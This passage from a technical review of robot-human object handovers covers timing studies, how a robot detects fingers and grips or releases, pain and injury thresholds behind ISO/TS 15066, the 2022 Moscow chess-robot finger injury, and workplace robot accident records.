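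The person decides where to hold the object, so a robot receiver can't rely on a fixed path alone. It could still keep most of the path familiar, as the bear did by heading first for the usual meeting place and correcting its course later. It could also stop at a familiar place just short of the person and let them close the gap, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Why the results seem to conflict

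Megyeri and colleagues' data support an early start, and Leusmann and colleagues' ratings mostly do too. Huang and colleagues' participants preferred robots that held back, and Käppler and colleagues' participants preferred a robot that ignored small movements of their hand. The table compares the main experiments with robots.

| Experiment | Robot's role | What the researchers varied | Second task | What people preferred |
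|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leusmann and colleagues | Receiver | Start time | None | A start about 3.4 s after the chime |
| Pan and colleagues, bear | Both | Reaction delay and arm speed | None | A 0.25 s delay and an arm that was not too fast |
| Huang and colleagues | Giver | When the next dish arrived | Arithmetic in half of the rounds | A robot that waited or adapted when they were busy |
| Käppler and colleagues | Giver | Fixed or hand-following path | None | The fixed path |

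The robot's role explains some of the conflict. A robot giver that arrives early holds the cup in the air, and the person still chooses when to touch it. People would probably feel the same pressure from a robot receiver as they did from the proactive robot, and still benefit from a predictable path. But an experiment with a robot giver can't show how people react to a gripper closing on something they are still holding.

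The studies also start timing at different points. Leusmann and colleagues contrast their 3.38 seconds with the 0.43 to 0.63 seconds that Controzzi and colleagues reported for people receiving objects from a robot, and suggest that the set-up, the robot's speed or the giver's greater concern for safety may explain the gap. Much of the gap could come from the time Leusmann's participants spent picking up the bottle. The bear's delays began when the ring left its cradle, which is later in the process than a chime. None of these figures measures the time since the person's hand came to rest, which an engineer would need to know to decide how long a robot should wait.

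Arm speed changes how much a delay matters. One extra second before the start makes an eight-second handover about an eighth longer, but it would nearly double a 1.2-second one. People working with a slow arm therefore have reason to want it to start early, while those working with a fast one may prefer a short pause to see what it is about to do.

Workload probably matters most in practice, but researchers have tested it least with robot receivers. Huang and colleagues found no effect of timing when people had nothing else to do, and most participants in the other studies also had no second task. As a next step, Leusmann and colleagues suggest giving people a second task and letting them choose when to hand things over. Until someone runs that experiment, the preference for an early reach applies only to people who stand facing the robot and hand over objects on cue.

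Faster handovers do not always earn better ratings. Huang and colleagues' proactive robot saved time but was rated worse, while people trusted Käppler and colleagues' hand-following robot less, with no reliable change in how long the exchange took. A designer who measures only time would choose the proactive robot for busy people, while one who looks only at ratings might choose the reactive one. The adaptive robot was somewhat slower than the proactive one but kept the better ratings.

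### What comfort ratings leave out

None of these experiments measured injury, and people's discomfort is a poor substitute for it. The discomfort score used in both Disney experiments combines six words: awkward, scary, strange, awful, dangerous and aggressive. A robot that seems awkward but harmless can therefore get the same score as one that seems smooth but dangerous. In the baton experiment, discomfort also fell steadily as people completed more handovers, even though the robot used the same grasps and speeds throughout and the hazard stayed the same.

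The researchers also took precautions to protect participants. Pan and colleagues chose a large ring for the bear partly because it kept people's hands away from the robot's, and in the baton experiment people stood behind a table that kept the rest of their body out of the arm's reach. *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (2025) used virtual reality because it would have been difficult to vary a real robot's movements consistently and safely. Simulations that also replace the person can count collisions with the hand with and without waiting, but they can't measure what people think of either.

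Even a larger experiment with real grippers would provide little evidence about rare injuries. If nobody were hurt in 800 handovers, the true injury rate could still be as high as 3 in 800, by a standard statistical rule. At that rate, a workshop robot that received 200 objects a day would cause about three injuries every four days.

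## Closing a gripper near fingers and pulling the object away

A robot taking an object from a person can hurt the person's hand only near the end of its reach. Over roughly the last half metre, it has to locate the hand and the object, rule out grasps that would touch the fingers, approach, close the gripper, check that the person has let go, and pull back. A mistake in one step may not cause harm until a later one. For example, if the vision software identifies a fingertip as part of a mug, the person feels nothing until the gripper closes.

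### Finding the fingers

The object partly hides the fingers, so it is hard for software to locate each one. Yang, Paxton and colleagues (2020), in *Human Grasp Classification for Reactive Human-to-Robot Handovers*, avoided this problem by classifying the whole hand. They trained a neural network on 151,551 images of eight people's hands to recognise five ways of holding a small block, such as flat on the palm or pinched from above, and two kinds of empty hand. For each way of holding the block, they chose an approach direction that would keep the gripper clear of the fingers. The program considers ten variations on that direction and discards any that would cause a collision or that the arm cannot reach. In the researchers' own tests, the robot got hold of the block on every attempt, compared with 67% when it always approached from the same direction.

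That design only handles blocks, whereas *Object-Independent Human-to-Robot Handovers using Real Time Robotic Vision* (Rosenberger, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot meant to take objects it has never seen. One neural network marks every pixel that belongs to a person's body, and another marks hands, even when only a fingertip shows. A third scores each point on the object as a place to grip. The program then discards any point on the person or within about five pixels of them. The researchers trained the body and hand networks on different images, so both are less likely to miss the same finger.

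*Reactive Human-to-Robot Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (Yang, Paxton and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for handing household objects to a robot. The system takes everything within 20 centimetres of the palm, labels part of it as hand and treats the rest as object. When it mislabelled an object as a hand, the robot found nothing to grasp and stayed away. If it mislabelled a finger as part of the object, the robot would treat the finger as something to grip.

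The hand network labelled 99.7% of pixels correctly, but most pixels are background. A stricter score, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged 68% across hand and background. Since the background must have scored close to 100%, the hand scored only about 36%. The "true" outlines came from an automatic method and were rough, which may explain part of the low score. The robot still avoided touching anyone's hand when six members of the researchers' lab each gave it ten objects.

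A wider margin around the hand allows for such errors. In *Learning human-to-robot handovers through 3D scene reconstruction*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) discarded any training grasp with part of the hand within 10 centimetres. Four people then held six objects still for the trained robot. For five of the objects, all of the successful grasps were safe for the hand, but for a blackboard eraser only 84% were.

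Caution can also keep the robot from taking the object at all. The program in *Towards safe human-to-robot handovers of unknown containers* (2021) estimates which part of a glass or cup is safe to grip. In 35 of 112 recordings, the estimated risk to the hand was too high, so the robot did not attempt the grasp.

### Empty hands and objects nobody is offering

Yang and colleagues' block-taking robot stays in its home position until four conditions hold: the hand has been in view for half a second, has stopped moving, is over the table, and is holding a block. The robot therefore doesn't reach for an empty hand, even if the person holds it out. But someone who pauses over the table with a block while reading the instructions meets all four conditions, so the robot can take a block that nobody has offered. Holding still amounted to an offer in the experiment because participants knew that the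 robot would take blocks only from a still hand, but it usually isn't an offer at a kitchen counter.

Rosenberger and colleagues' robot does not move until it detects a graspable object within reach. They trained the detector on 80 kinds of object but set its threshold low so that it would also detect unfamiliar ones, even if it mislabeled them. The robot ignores anything labeled as a person, so an empty hand should not set the arm moving, but a mug in someone's hand will, whether or not they are offering it. The researchers assumed a cooperative partner and left for future work the problem of distinguishing an empty hand, a hand holding something for another purpose, and a hand offering an object.

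### The last ten centimetres

These robots are least able to respond to the hand just before they touch the object. The block-taking robot rechecks its conditions ten times a second and retreats if the gripper comes within 20 centimetres of either hand outside the planned approach. But just before contact, the gripper may block the camera's view, so the robot makes its final movement and closes the gripper in one uninterrupted action. If the hand shifts during that action, the gripper can hit the knuckles or close on a finger.

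The household-object robot follows the hand until the gripper is 10 centimetres from its planned grasp, then it also finishes the movement without tracking the hand. It updates its choice of grasps five times a second. A hand moving at half a metre per second would travel 10 centimetres between updates, as far as that entire final movement. Yang and colleagues also programmed the gripper to aim 5 centimetres beyond the planned grasp so that it pushes firmly onto the object, assuming that the person would adapt. Someone whose elbow is resting against a wall can't move back, so the push could bend their wrist.

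The camera that Rosenberger and colleagues mounted on the gripper cannot measure anything closer than 10.5 centimetres. Their program averages the best gripping point over five images and then keeps that point, because their computers were too slow to recalculate it for every image. The program keeps checking for body parts and cancels the handover if one comes too close to the gripping point. The arm slows markedly over the last 7 centimetres to give the person time to react. If the joints register a collision, the robot stops, opens its gripper, waits three seconds and withdraws.

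The system's four developers handed it 13 kinds of object in 520 trials, and 81.9% of the handovers succeeded. In about 30 of the failed handovers, an observer stopped the robot because it might have acted unsafely, most often after the giver had moved the object. The automatic checks had not stopped the arm by then. The givers knew how the robot worked, so a stranger would be more likely to move at the wrong moment, and in a home there may be no observer.

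### When the gripper closes

Clamping and squeezing are the most common injuries from industrial robots, according to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*. After the block-taking robot closes its gripper, its program checks whether the jaws have shut completely. If they have, the program counts the attempt as a miss; otherwise, it counts the block as held and moves the gripper to the table. A finger between the jaws would also keep them apart, so the check cannot distinguish a pinched finger from a held block.

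Nine people tried the robot in three rounds. In the second round, after they had seen the five recommended ways of holding a block, 90% of the robot's grasps succeeded. In the third round, they counted faces in a music video while handing over the blocks, and the success rate fell to 68%. Several complained that the gripper had pinched their fingers. One started holding the blocks on an open palm to reduce the risk, and another "had to look at the robot every 10s or so". Yang and colleagues attributed the problems partly to grasps that were hard for the arm to reach and partly to hands that drifted while people watched the video. They had argued for a robot that reaches in because surgeons, among others, need to keep their attention on their work, yet participants complained of pinches when their attention was elsewhere.

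An open palm keeps the fingers out of the way, but a robot can hardly pick a screw off a palm without touching skin. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows contact but limits its force, which stayed below 10 newtons in 360 such pick-ups.

### How hard the robot pulls

In the first designs published by Yang's and Rosenberger's teams, the arm carries the object away as soon as the gripper has closed, with no check that the person has let go. If they haven't, the arm pulls on their fingers and wrist.

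Pan and colleagues' baton experiment shows what affects the strength of that pull. Participants did three handovers for each combination of starting position (arm raised or lowered), grasp (quick or careful) and retraction speed (10 or 20 centimetres per second).

The starting position of the robot's arm changed how people held the baton but not the forces. When the arm started raised, people tilted the baton up by 10.7 degrees on average, which was closer to the gripper's own angle than the 14.8 degrees they used when it started lowered. They also varied less in how far to the side they held the baton and which way they pointed it. People seem to use a raised gripper as a guide to where the object should go.

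The careful grasp roughly halved the peak pull, partly because the robot was pressing lightly against the person when it started to draw back. In the quick grasp, the magnet was already pulling. For example, if the robot goes from pressing with 2 newtons to pulling with 4, the force changes by 6 newtons. If it starts by pulling with 2 newtons, the same change brings the pull to 8. When Pan and colleagues measured the change in force instead of the peak, they found no reliable difference between the two grasps. They suggest that people let go when they feel a large enough change in force.

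Doubling the speed at which the arm pulled back nearly doubled the force by every measure. At the slower speed, the force peaked after 147 milliseconds on average, close to the 150 milliseconds that Pan and colleagues allow for a person to respond. At the faster speed it peaked much sooner, and several participants said the robot yanked the baton from their hand. An arm moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 3 centimetres in 150 milliseconds, before even someone who wants to let go can do so.

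The forces fell with practice, but that doesn't help a first-time user. Pulls also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.11 newtons, which was larger than their average. The magnet limited the force because it came off the baton if someone refused to let go, whereas a gripper clamped round a mug handle would hold on. Pan and colleagues conclude that a robot should limit its speed until it can tell that the person has released the object.

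### Telling a grip from a touch

A robot that hands objects to people faces a similar problem, since it has to detect when the person has a firm hold. In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, Li, Shao and Hsu use a force sensor in the robot's wrist. If a person's hand brushes the bottom of the object, the sensor registers an upward push, just as it would if the person had grasped the object and begun to lift it. To distinguish the two, the robot moves the object slightly up and down. A hand that has gripped the object resists both movements, while one that is only touching it from below resists only the downward movement.

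The program describes the hand's response with two straight lines:

force = *a* × *u* when the robot tries to move up, and *b* × *u* when it tries to move down

*u* is the speed the controller asks for, and *a* and *b* describe how strongly the hand resists in each direction. The program starts with a wide range of plausible values for both and narrows it with Bayesian regression, a standard way of updating an estimate as data come in. It uses the latest 200 measurements, which cover one second. If the robot has only tried moving down, it has a good estimate of *b* but a poor one of *a*. Ten times a second, the program therefore compares 11 possible target heights, up to 2 centimetres above or below the gripper, and favours the one likely to reduce the uncertainty in these estimates most.

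The robot lets go only when it is 99% confident that the hand can push up with half the object's weight, push up with 0.5 newtons, and push down with 0.5 newtons. For a 300-gram mug, half the weight is about 1.5 newtons.

Twelve blindfolded people each received 10 of 30 rigid objects with this probing method and with two simpler ones. Three experts who did not know which method was in use judged from video whether the person had a firm grasp when the robot let go. They judged the grasp firm in 97.5% of handovers with the probing method. The rate was 67.5% when the robot let go whenever it sensed a force above 1 newton, a method that often dropped objects at the first touch. The rate was 65% when the robot waited until the person had taken most of the weight. That method released light objects too early and sometimes failed to release heavy ones.

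People still gave the 1-newton method slightly better scores for usability and effort. One participant said the probing robot sometimes took "too long to check". Li, Shao and Hsu add that a strong sideways push can cause the robot to make a mistake, because it measures only vertical forces.

### Confirming that the person has let go

A receiving robot could use the same small movements after closing its gripper. Its sensor would register resistance in both directions if the person is still holding the mug, and only the mug's weight if they have let go. Nobody in these studies tested this, and the decision rule would have to change. A giving robot can treat resistance in only one direction as a mere touch and hold on. For a receiving robot, that resistance might come from a finger hooked through the mug's handle, which the arm would drag along as it pulled back. The receiving robot should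 move away only when the sensor readings strongly indicate almost no resistance in the direction it is about to go.

*Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover* compared two versions of a policy for letting go of a box, using recordings full of taps, shakes and false starts. The version that received only the current force signalled a release 51 times in ten recordings, compared with three times for the version that received about 0.9 seconds of touch history. A person handing over a mug may likewise loosen their grip for a moment and then tighten it again, so a robot taking it should look for a lasting absence of resistance.

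Probing can't distinguish a finger trapped between the gripper and the mug from a hand that is still holding on, because both would resist movement both ways. A robot programmed to wait for release would then keep the finger clamped. To avoid this, it could open its gripper if the resistance lasts too long, as Rosenberger and colleagues' robot does after a collision, but it would drop the mug if the person were no longer holding it.

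### When the object can hurt

Even a gentle robot can injure someone with a dangerous object. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests in which the German Aerospace Center fitted robots with tools such as screwdrivers, knives and needles. Without collision detection, the tools went deep into soft tissue such as lamb.

Newton (2023), in *Assisting during microsurgery*, tells nurses to pass sharp instruments with the sharp end facing away from the surgeon, who might otherwise reach out and be cut. This protects a human receiver, but if someone offers a knife with the handle facing a robot, their own fingers are near the blade, and the robot's pull could draw the edge through them. It would be safer for the person to keep hold of the handle and let the gripper take the blade, provided the gripper can hold it securely.

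Hot liquid can burn the giver if the robot squeezes a soft cup, tilts it or tugs it free. The program in *Towards safe human-to-robot handovers of unknown containers* treats a container as empty when it cannot estimate the contents, which is risky with an opaque mug of coffee. The mug may also fall if the person lets go before the gripper has a secure hold. Ortenzi and colleagues note that human givers detect a falling object mainly by sight, so someone looking elsewhere may react too late.

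### Holding out an open gripper

A robot can keep its gripper open and still until the person puts the object in it. Yang and colleagues call this approach simple and practical, but object that it puts the burden on the person, who may have limited movement. The table compares the hazards.

| Hazard | Robot reaches in | Robot holds out an open gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Arm strikes the hand | Possible if the hand moves or the camera misjudges its position | The person may bump into the gripper, but it is not moving |
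| Robot takes something not on offer | Possible | Unlikely, since the person has to bring the object |
| Gripper pinches a finger | Possible | Possible |
| Arm tugs the hand | Possible if it pulls back before release | The same |
| Object cuts, burns or spills | Possible throughout | Possible, though the person controls the approach |
| Strain from reaching | Lower | Higher |

A robot that waits still needs a signal to close its gripper. If it closes when something touches the inside of the jaws, a fingertip can trigger it as easily as a mug. A person pushing an object well into the gripper may even bring their fingers closer to the jaws than a careful reach by the robot would. The person could hold the far end of the object, but a pen or a small screw leaves little room for that. Whether it waits or reaches, the robot would reduce this risk by closing slowly, with low force and only after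 a clear signal, and by checking that the person has let go before pulling back.

Current guidance for operating theatres favours indirect handovers through a neutral zone, such as a tray or a magnetic mat, according to *Perioperative Strategies to Reduce Occupational HIV Exposure in Head and Neck*. *Efficacy of a Novel Intraoperative Engineered Sharps Injury Prevention Device* reports that up to 16% of sharps injuries happen while people pass instruments from hand to hand. A robot could collect a knife from a tray in the same way once the person's hand has left it.

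## How much contact hurts or injures a person

A pinched finger may be a nuisance or an injury, depending on how hard the gripper presses, over what area, and whose finger it is. Most of what engineers know about this comes from volunteers who let a machine press or strike them until they first reported slight pain. The force or pressure at that point is called pain onset. Designers usually base limits on pain rather than injury because, according to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, nobody has accurate data on mild injuries, experiments that cause them raise ethical problems, and pain normally comes before injury.

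Much of this research aims to check or replace the limits in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots that covers 29 places on the body. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), the pressure limits come from an experiment on 100 people by Melia and colleagues at the University of Mainz, but the force limits are estimates from older literature. The specification treats these estimates as preliminary, and Behrens and colleagues set out to replace them with measurements.

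### Pressing and striking volunteers

Researchers tested 112 people at 28 places on the body. The study's doctors ruled out a 29th, a neck muscle, because a blow there might damage nerves that control essential functions. They also had the researchers test arms and legs first, and approved the more delicate places only once it was clear that pain came well before injury.

To test pinching, the researchers used an algometer, a device that presses on the body and measures the force. The volunteer wore a sleep mask and headphones that played nature sounds, while straps and cushions held the hand or other body part still. An operator turned a crank that pushed a rod into the skin at one millimetre per second. As soon as the pressure became slightly painful, the volunteer pressed a switch and the rod sprang back. The operator repeated the test at least three times at each spot, with at least 45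 seconds of rest between tests.

For impacts, the researchers used a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms, roughly the moving mass of a collaborative robot in a collision. It struck about every five seconds, at a slightly higher speed each time, until the volunteer said "stop" or it reached 1.25 metres per second. If the volunteer said "stop", the threshold lay between the last two blows, so the researchers took the midpoint. If the volunteer felt no pain at top speed, they used the force of the last blow, which understates what the person could have tolerated.

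Each machine could carry either of two tips. A foam disc 3 centimetres across imitated the blunt parts of a robot, and a round-edged aluminium block 1.4 centimetres square imitated the narrower parts. The team derived force limits from the disc and pressure limits from the block. They did not test sharp shapes, which ISO/TS 15066 forbids on the surface of a collaborative robot.

No volunteer took every test. The disc pinched the hands of 41 people, the pendulum struck the hands of 40, and the metal block pinched the hands of only 11. Most of the results for the head come from about 20 people.

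The table shows the force limits that Behrens and colleagues propose for the hand and for two places on the head. The last column gives the existing ISO/TS 15066 limits for pinching, as Han, Park and colleagues (2022) list them in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*.

| Place | Proposed limit, pinching | Proposed limit, impact | Existing limit, pinching |
|---|---|---|---|
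| Forefinger pad | 150 N | 390 N | 140 N |
| Forefinger end joint | 160 N | 370 N | 140 N |
| Ball of the thumb | 120 N | 260 N | 140 N |
| Palm | 150 N | 330 N | 140 N |
| Back of the hand | 150 N | 250 N | 140 N |
| Temple | 60 N | 90 N | 130 N |
| Masticatory (chewing) muscle | 40 N | 70 N | 65 N |

A force of 150 newtons is about the weight of 15 kilograms, so the hand can take a good deal of blunt pressure. For pinching, the new measurements roughly agree with the old estimates. The head is much more sensitive, so a robot that stays within the limits for the hand could still hurt someone who bends down to look at the gripper.

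The figures are not very precise. For pinching at the forefinger pad, the 95% confidence interval runs from 112 to 207 newtons, so the difference between the proposed limit and the existing one means little.

The tests also differ from a handover in two important ways. The volunteer's finger lay on a cushioned support, whereas a finger caught against a mug would have a hard surface on both sides. The rod also sprang back at the first sign of pain, but a gripper would keep squeezing if the robot had misidentified the finger as part of the mug.

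### What a limit at the 75th percentile allows

Each proposed limit is the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, adjusted to a workforce that is 70% male. About three in four people would feel pain at that load, because their thresholds are below it.

The percentile comes from a curve that Behrens and colleagues fitted to their results:

share of people in pain = 1 / (1 + (M / F)^k)

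F is the force, M is the force at which half of people feel pain, and k is larger when people's thresholds are more alike. For pinching the forefinger pad with the foam disc, their results give an M of about 100 newtons and a k of about 2.7. On this curve, 5% of people feel pain at 34 newtons, 10% at 45, 25% at 67, 50% at 100 and 75% at 150. A limit meant to spare nine in ten people from pain would therefore be 45 newtons, less than a third of the proposed limit.

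Behrens and colleagues chose the 75th percentile because the pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 use it. They also say the specification forbids any unintended contact that goes beyond the onset of pain. Both statements can be true only if "the onset of pain" means the threshold of a fairly tolerant person. Three-quarters of people have a lower threshold and would already feel pain from a contact at the limit.

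On the hand, the researchers adjusted for sex only at the palm, where they judged the difference between men and women large enough to include. At the proposed palm limit of 150 newtons, 89% of women and 67% of men would feel pain, according to their curve. A designer could use the same curve to set a limit for a different group, such as the staff of a hospital ward where most nurses are women.

### Why the pressure limits are in doubt

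Force limits suit broad, padded surfaces. The jaws of a gripper and the handle of a mug are narrower, so pressure is often the better guide to what they do to a finger, though it is harder to measure. Behrens and colleagues covered the face of the metal block with a thin film of sensors that did not reach the rounded corners, so they calculated the missing values. Melia and colleagues had done much the same with an identical block. Behrens and colleagues began a computer simulation to check the method but did not have the money to finish it.

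The two teams' results differ widely. Behrens and colleagues compared the pressures at which 90% of people would feel pain, using the 11 volunteers they had tested by the same method as Melia's team used. For the forefinger pad, Melia's figure was 402 newtons per square centimetre and Behrens's was 117. For the palm, the figures were 356 and 81. Averaged over the whole body, Melia's values were nearly three times as high.

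Results from eleven people are weak evidence against results from a hundred, but Behrens and colleagues also found possible problems in the larger study, by Melia and colleagues. Its published 80th percentiles are identical to the 90th percentiles in an earlier report by the same team. Its results for the abdomen are also hard to reconcile, with a pressure of 335 newtons per square centimetre but a force of 36 newtons. If soft tissue spreads the load evenly over at least one square centimetre of the block, that pressure needs a force of about 335 newtons.

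Two experiments at Kyung Hee University in South Korea provide a further check. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* used a motor to press a block of the same size into 15 places on 90 men aged 20 to 50, again at one millimetre per second. Three years later, Han and colleagues clamped 29 places on 40 men aged 20 to 29, using a small hard probe to measure pressure and a wide rubber one to measure force. The table compares the pressures at which three in four people felt pain. Every row except the last is for the non-dominant hand.

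| Source | People | Forefinger pad | Palm | Back of the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/TS 15066 limit | 100 | 270 N/cm² | 260 N/cm² | 190 N/cm² |
| *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* | 90 | 201 N/cm² | 119 N/cm² | 234 N/cm² |
| Han and colleagues, 2022 | 40 | 135 N/cm² | 88 N/cm² | 148 N/cm² |
| Behrens and colleagues | 11 | 70 N/cm² | 60 N/cm² | 170 N/cm² |

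In all three later experiments, the measurements for the palm and the forefinger pad were well below the existing limit. The results agree most closely for the palm, where the limit is two to four times as high as the measurements. For the back of the hand, two experiments gave results below the limit and one gave a result above it.

The thresholds vary partly because the researchers asked people to report different things. In the 2019 experiment, volunteers stopped the machine at a pain score of 4 or 5 out of 10, which the researchers described as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. In the 2022 experiment, volunteers pressed a button when pressure first became painful, a moment they had been trained to notice. The same university ran both experiments, and its thresholds for these three places on the hand were 26 to 37% lower in 2022. The site may also matter. The 2019 paper calls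 one of its sites the index finger pad but describes it as the finger's joint, approached from the back of the hand, where the skin lies close to the bone.

Behrens and colleagues gave their volunteers the same instruction as Melia's team, so the definition of pain cannot explain the gap between the two teams' results. If Behrens's later measurements are right, a gripper could meet the existing pressure limit for a fingertip and still hurt nearly everyone.

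Han and colleagues also compared forces with the specification's limits. Three in four of their volunteers felt pain in the palm at 84 to 104 newtons, depending on the hand, and in the back of the hand at 87 to 96 newtons. The limit is 140 newtons. Across the 29 places, pain began below the published limits for both force and pressure, except at the forefinger pad, where the force was about equal to the limit on one hand and somewhat above it on the other.

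These forces are also lower than the 150 newtons that Behrens and colleagues propose for both the palm and the back of the hand. The volunteers' age may be one reason. In the 2019 experiment, men under 30 had lower thresholds than older men at every site, though the difference was under 3% at the finger and the back of the hand. The studies also used different probes, one rubber and one foam. An engineer can most safely assume that a blunt pinch of around 100 newtons will hurt many people and one of 150 will hurt most.

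### When the robot knocks the hand

People can take more force from an impact than from a pinch. In Behrens and colleagues' results, the force limits for impact average 1.8 times those for pinching, but the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body. It is 2.6 for the forefinger pad and 1.7 for the back of the hand.

ISO/TS 15066 sets the force limit for a knock at twice the limit for pinching everywhere on the body, as Han, Park and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*. For the hand, this gives 280 newtons. That is cautious for a fingertip, where the measured value is 390, but slightly too high for the back of the hand, where it is 250. On Behrens and colleagues' curve, a knock of 280 newtons on the back of the hand would hurt about four people in five. A gripper that arrives while someone is still bringing a mug forward is quite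 likely to hit the back of their hand, because their fingertips are behind the mug or around it.

The 2024 experiment shows how much these numbers depend on the set-up. A pendulum of about 13 kilograms struck 37 men aged 19 to 32 on the upper arm and thigh, first at 0.8 metres per second and then faster in small steps until it hurt. Unlike Behrens and colleagues, the researchers left the arm or leg free to move. They used two aluminium shapes, a wedge with an edge rounded to a 5-millimetre radius and a cylinder with a 40-millimetre radius.

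On the upper arm, three in four men felt pain at 168 newtons from the wedge and at 272 newtons from the cylinder. Behrens and colleagues found a figure of 115 newtons with their disc, and the existing limit is 300 newtons. Han and colleagues attribute their higher results partly to the free arm and partly to the larger contact area, and say that the sex of the volunteers and the material of the striker probably also mattered. They conclude that a single force limit for each part of the body may not be enough for robots of many different shapes. They also tried to record pressure, but the film did not cover the contact properly and was probably too slow to catch the peak.

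A giver's hand can usually swing away, so the test with a free arm is closer to a handover than the one with straps. But the researchers left the hand out of the free-arm test because a blow could break its protruding bones. The only measurements of knocks to the hand in this group of studies therefore come from Behrens and colleagues' 40 volunteers, whose hands were strapped down and hit by a pendulum moving at no more than 1.25 metres per second. The force of a knock rises roughly in proportion to speed, so engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit.

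### From pain to bruising

A robot can cause pain without causing injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling from blunt contact begins at about three times the load at which pain begins. Applied to their own limits, this ratio suggests that a pinched fingertip would begin to bruise at around 450 newtons. Whether pain is too strict a limit depends on how much saving a few seconds is worth.

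The factor of three is only a rough estimate. Behrens and colleagues know of only one experiment, a pilot study, that measured the onset of injury in more than one person. Their own results support the weaker claim that loads at the onset of pain do no damage, since none of their 112 volunteers had a mark that the researchers counted as an injury. In the 2019 Korean experiment, a dermatologist examined 4,050 photographs taken immediately after the pressing. The skin was dented in 44% of them and red in 31%. Three people had scratches. Most marks faded within hours, and nobody reported any the next day.

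In a 2022 study by Han and colleagues, the operator kept turning the wheel after each volunteer first reported pain, until the person could bear no more. On the finger pads, palms and backs of the hands, people reached this limit at 3.4 to 5 times the force at which pain began. On the finger pads, the limit was over 500 newtons. Yet very few people had even minor bruises, and a specialist who examined them found that nobody needed hospital treatment. The paper's text reports no skin reaction of grade 3 or above on a five-grade scale, but the captions to its example photographs describe grade 3 reactions, including purple patches of bleeding under the skin. Still, the results suggest that when a blunt object presses slowly on healthy young men, pain begins well below the force that injures them.

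That margin is smaller for people who are more sensitive to pain. One person in ten feels pain at the fingertip by 45 newtons, so the proposed limit of 150 newtons is more than three times their threshold. If bruising began at three times each person's pain threshold, a tenth of people could bruise at the limit. Nobody has shown that bruising follows pain threshold in this way, and a person can be sensitive to pain but have tough skin, or the reverse. Still, a ratio between two averages does not guarantee the same margin for everyone.

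The ratio also covers only blunt contact. A metal edge pressed with 10 newtons against a tenth of a square centimetre of skin exerts 100 newtons per square centimetre, which exceeds the limit of 70 that Behrens and colleagues propose for pinching the forefinger pad. Such an edge is sharper than anything they tested. A knife or a broken mug can cut skin with even less force. None of these experiments approached the force that breaks a bone.

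### People nobody has tested

All of these volunteers were healthy, and nearly all were of working age. Behrens and colleagues accepted people between 16 and 67 and excluded anyone with a condition that might cause complications or distort the results. The Korean experiments included no women and nobody over 50. Han and colleagues also excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure, nerve or joint disease, or abnormal sensation.

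These precautions are sensible in an experiment that hurts people, but they mean the limits fit factory workers better than people in a household or hospital ward. A robot that fetches and carries for people at home would often take things from children, people in their eighties, and people who have a robot because they are ill.

For some of these people, pain may be a poor warning of injury. Han and colleagues note that skin becomes more vulnerable to damage with age. In the 2019 experiment, pain thresholds also tended to rise with age, though the oldest volunteer was 50 and the trend was too weak to be reliable at the finger or the back of the hand. If the trend continued into old age, an elderly person might bruise at a lower force than a younger person but feel pain only at a higher one, which would narrow the gap between pain and injury that the limits depend on. Someone with little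 feeling in their fingers might not notice a pinch at all, and so would not pull away or call out.

Children have smaller fingers, so the same force presses on a smaller area of skin and bone. None of these experiments shows how much less force they can tolerate. A designer could apply an extra safety factor, but would have to guess its size.

### A broken finger in Moscow

In July 2022, a robot arm broke the finger of a seven-year-old boy who was playing chess against it at the Moscow Chess Open. The Washington Times (2022) describes a video in which the arm removes a piece from the board and the boy quickly moves his own piece onto the same square. As he sets the piece down, the gripper reaches for it and closes on his finger. Freeing him took about 15 seconds. Associated Press' *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022) reports that four adults rushed in to help.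 The boy returned the next day and finished the tournament with his finger in a cast.

The boy was putting a piece on a board, not handing it over, but the gripper closed on it while he was still holding it, as happens when a robot takes a mug too soon. The contact was also clearly quasi-static, since the boy could not pull his finger free. If the gripper had opened when it met something unexpected, or if a bystander could have opened it by hand, the same mistake might have caused only a brief pinch.

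The news reports do not establish why the chess robot broke the boy's finger. The Irish Times' *Chess robot grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent* (2022) quotes the Russian grandmaster Sergey Karjakin, who blamed "some kind of software error or something". Chess officials partly blamed the boy. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy's Finger* (2022), the president of the Moscow Chess Federation, Sergei Lazarev, said that the boy "should have given time for the robot to respond". Sergei Smagin of the Russian Chess Federation thought the boy had probably broken the safety rules because he was short of time.

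A rule that makes the person wait for the robot protects people only as long as they remember it, and a child in a hurry to move is likely to forget. Lazarev also said that the federation had rented the robot and that it had appeared at many earlier events without incident. That record shows that such accidents were uncommon but doesn't establish that the gripper was safe around a finger.

### What accident records show

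Workplace records contain far more cases, though with much less detail. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of these accidents and caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots mostly broke people's legs and feet. The paper recommends collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet, and measures that limit harm to fingers after contact. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* adds that pinching or pinning was among the most common ways people were hurt in these reports.

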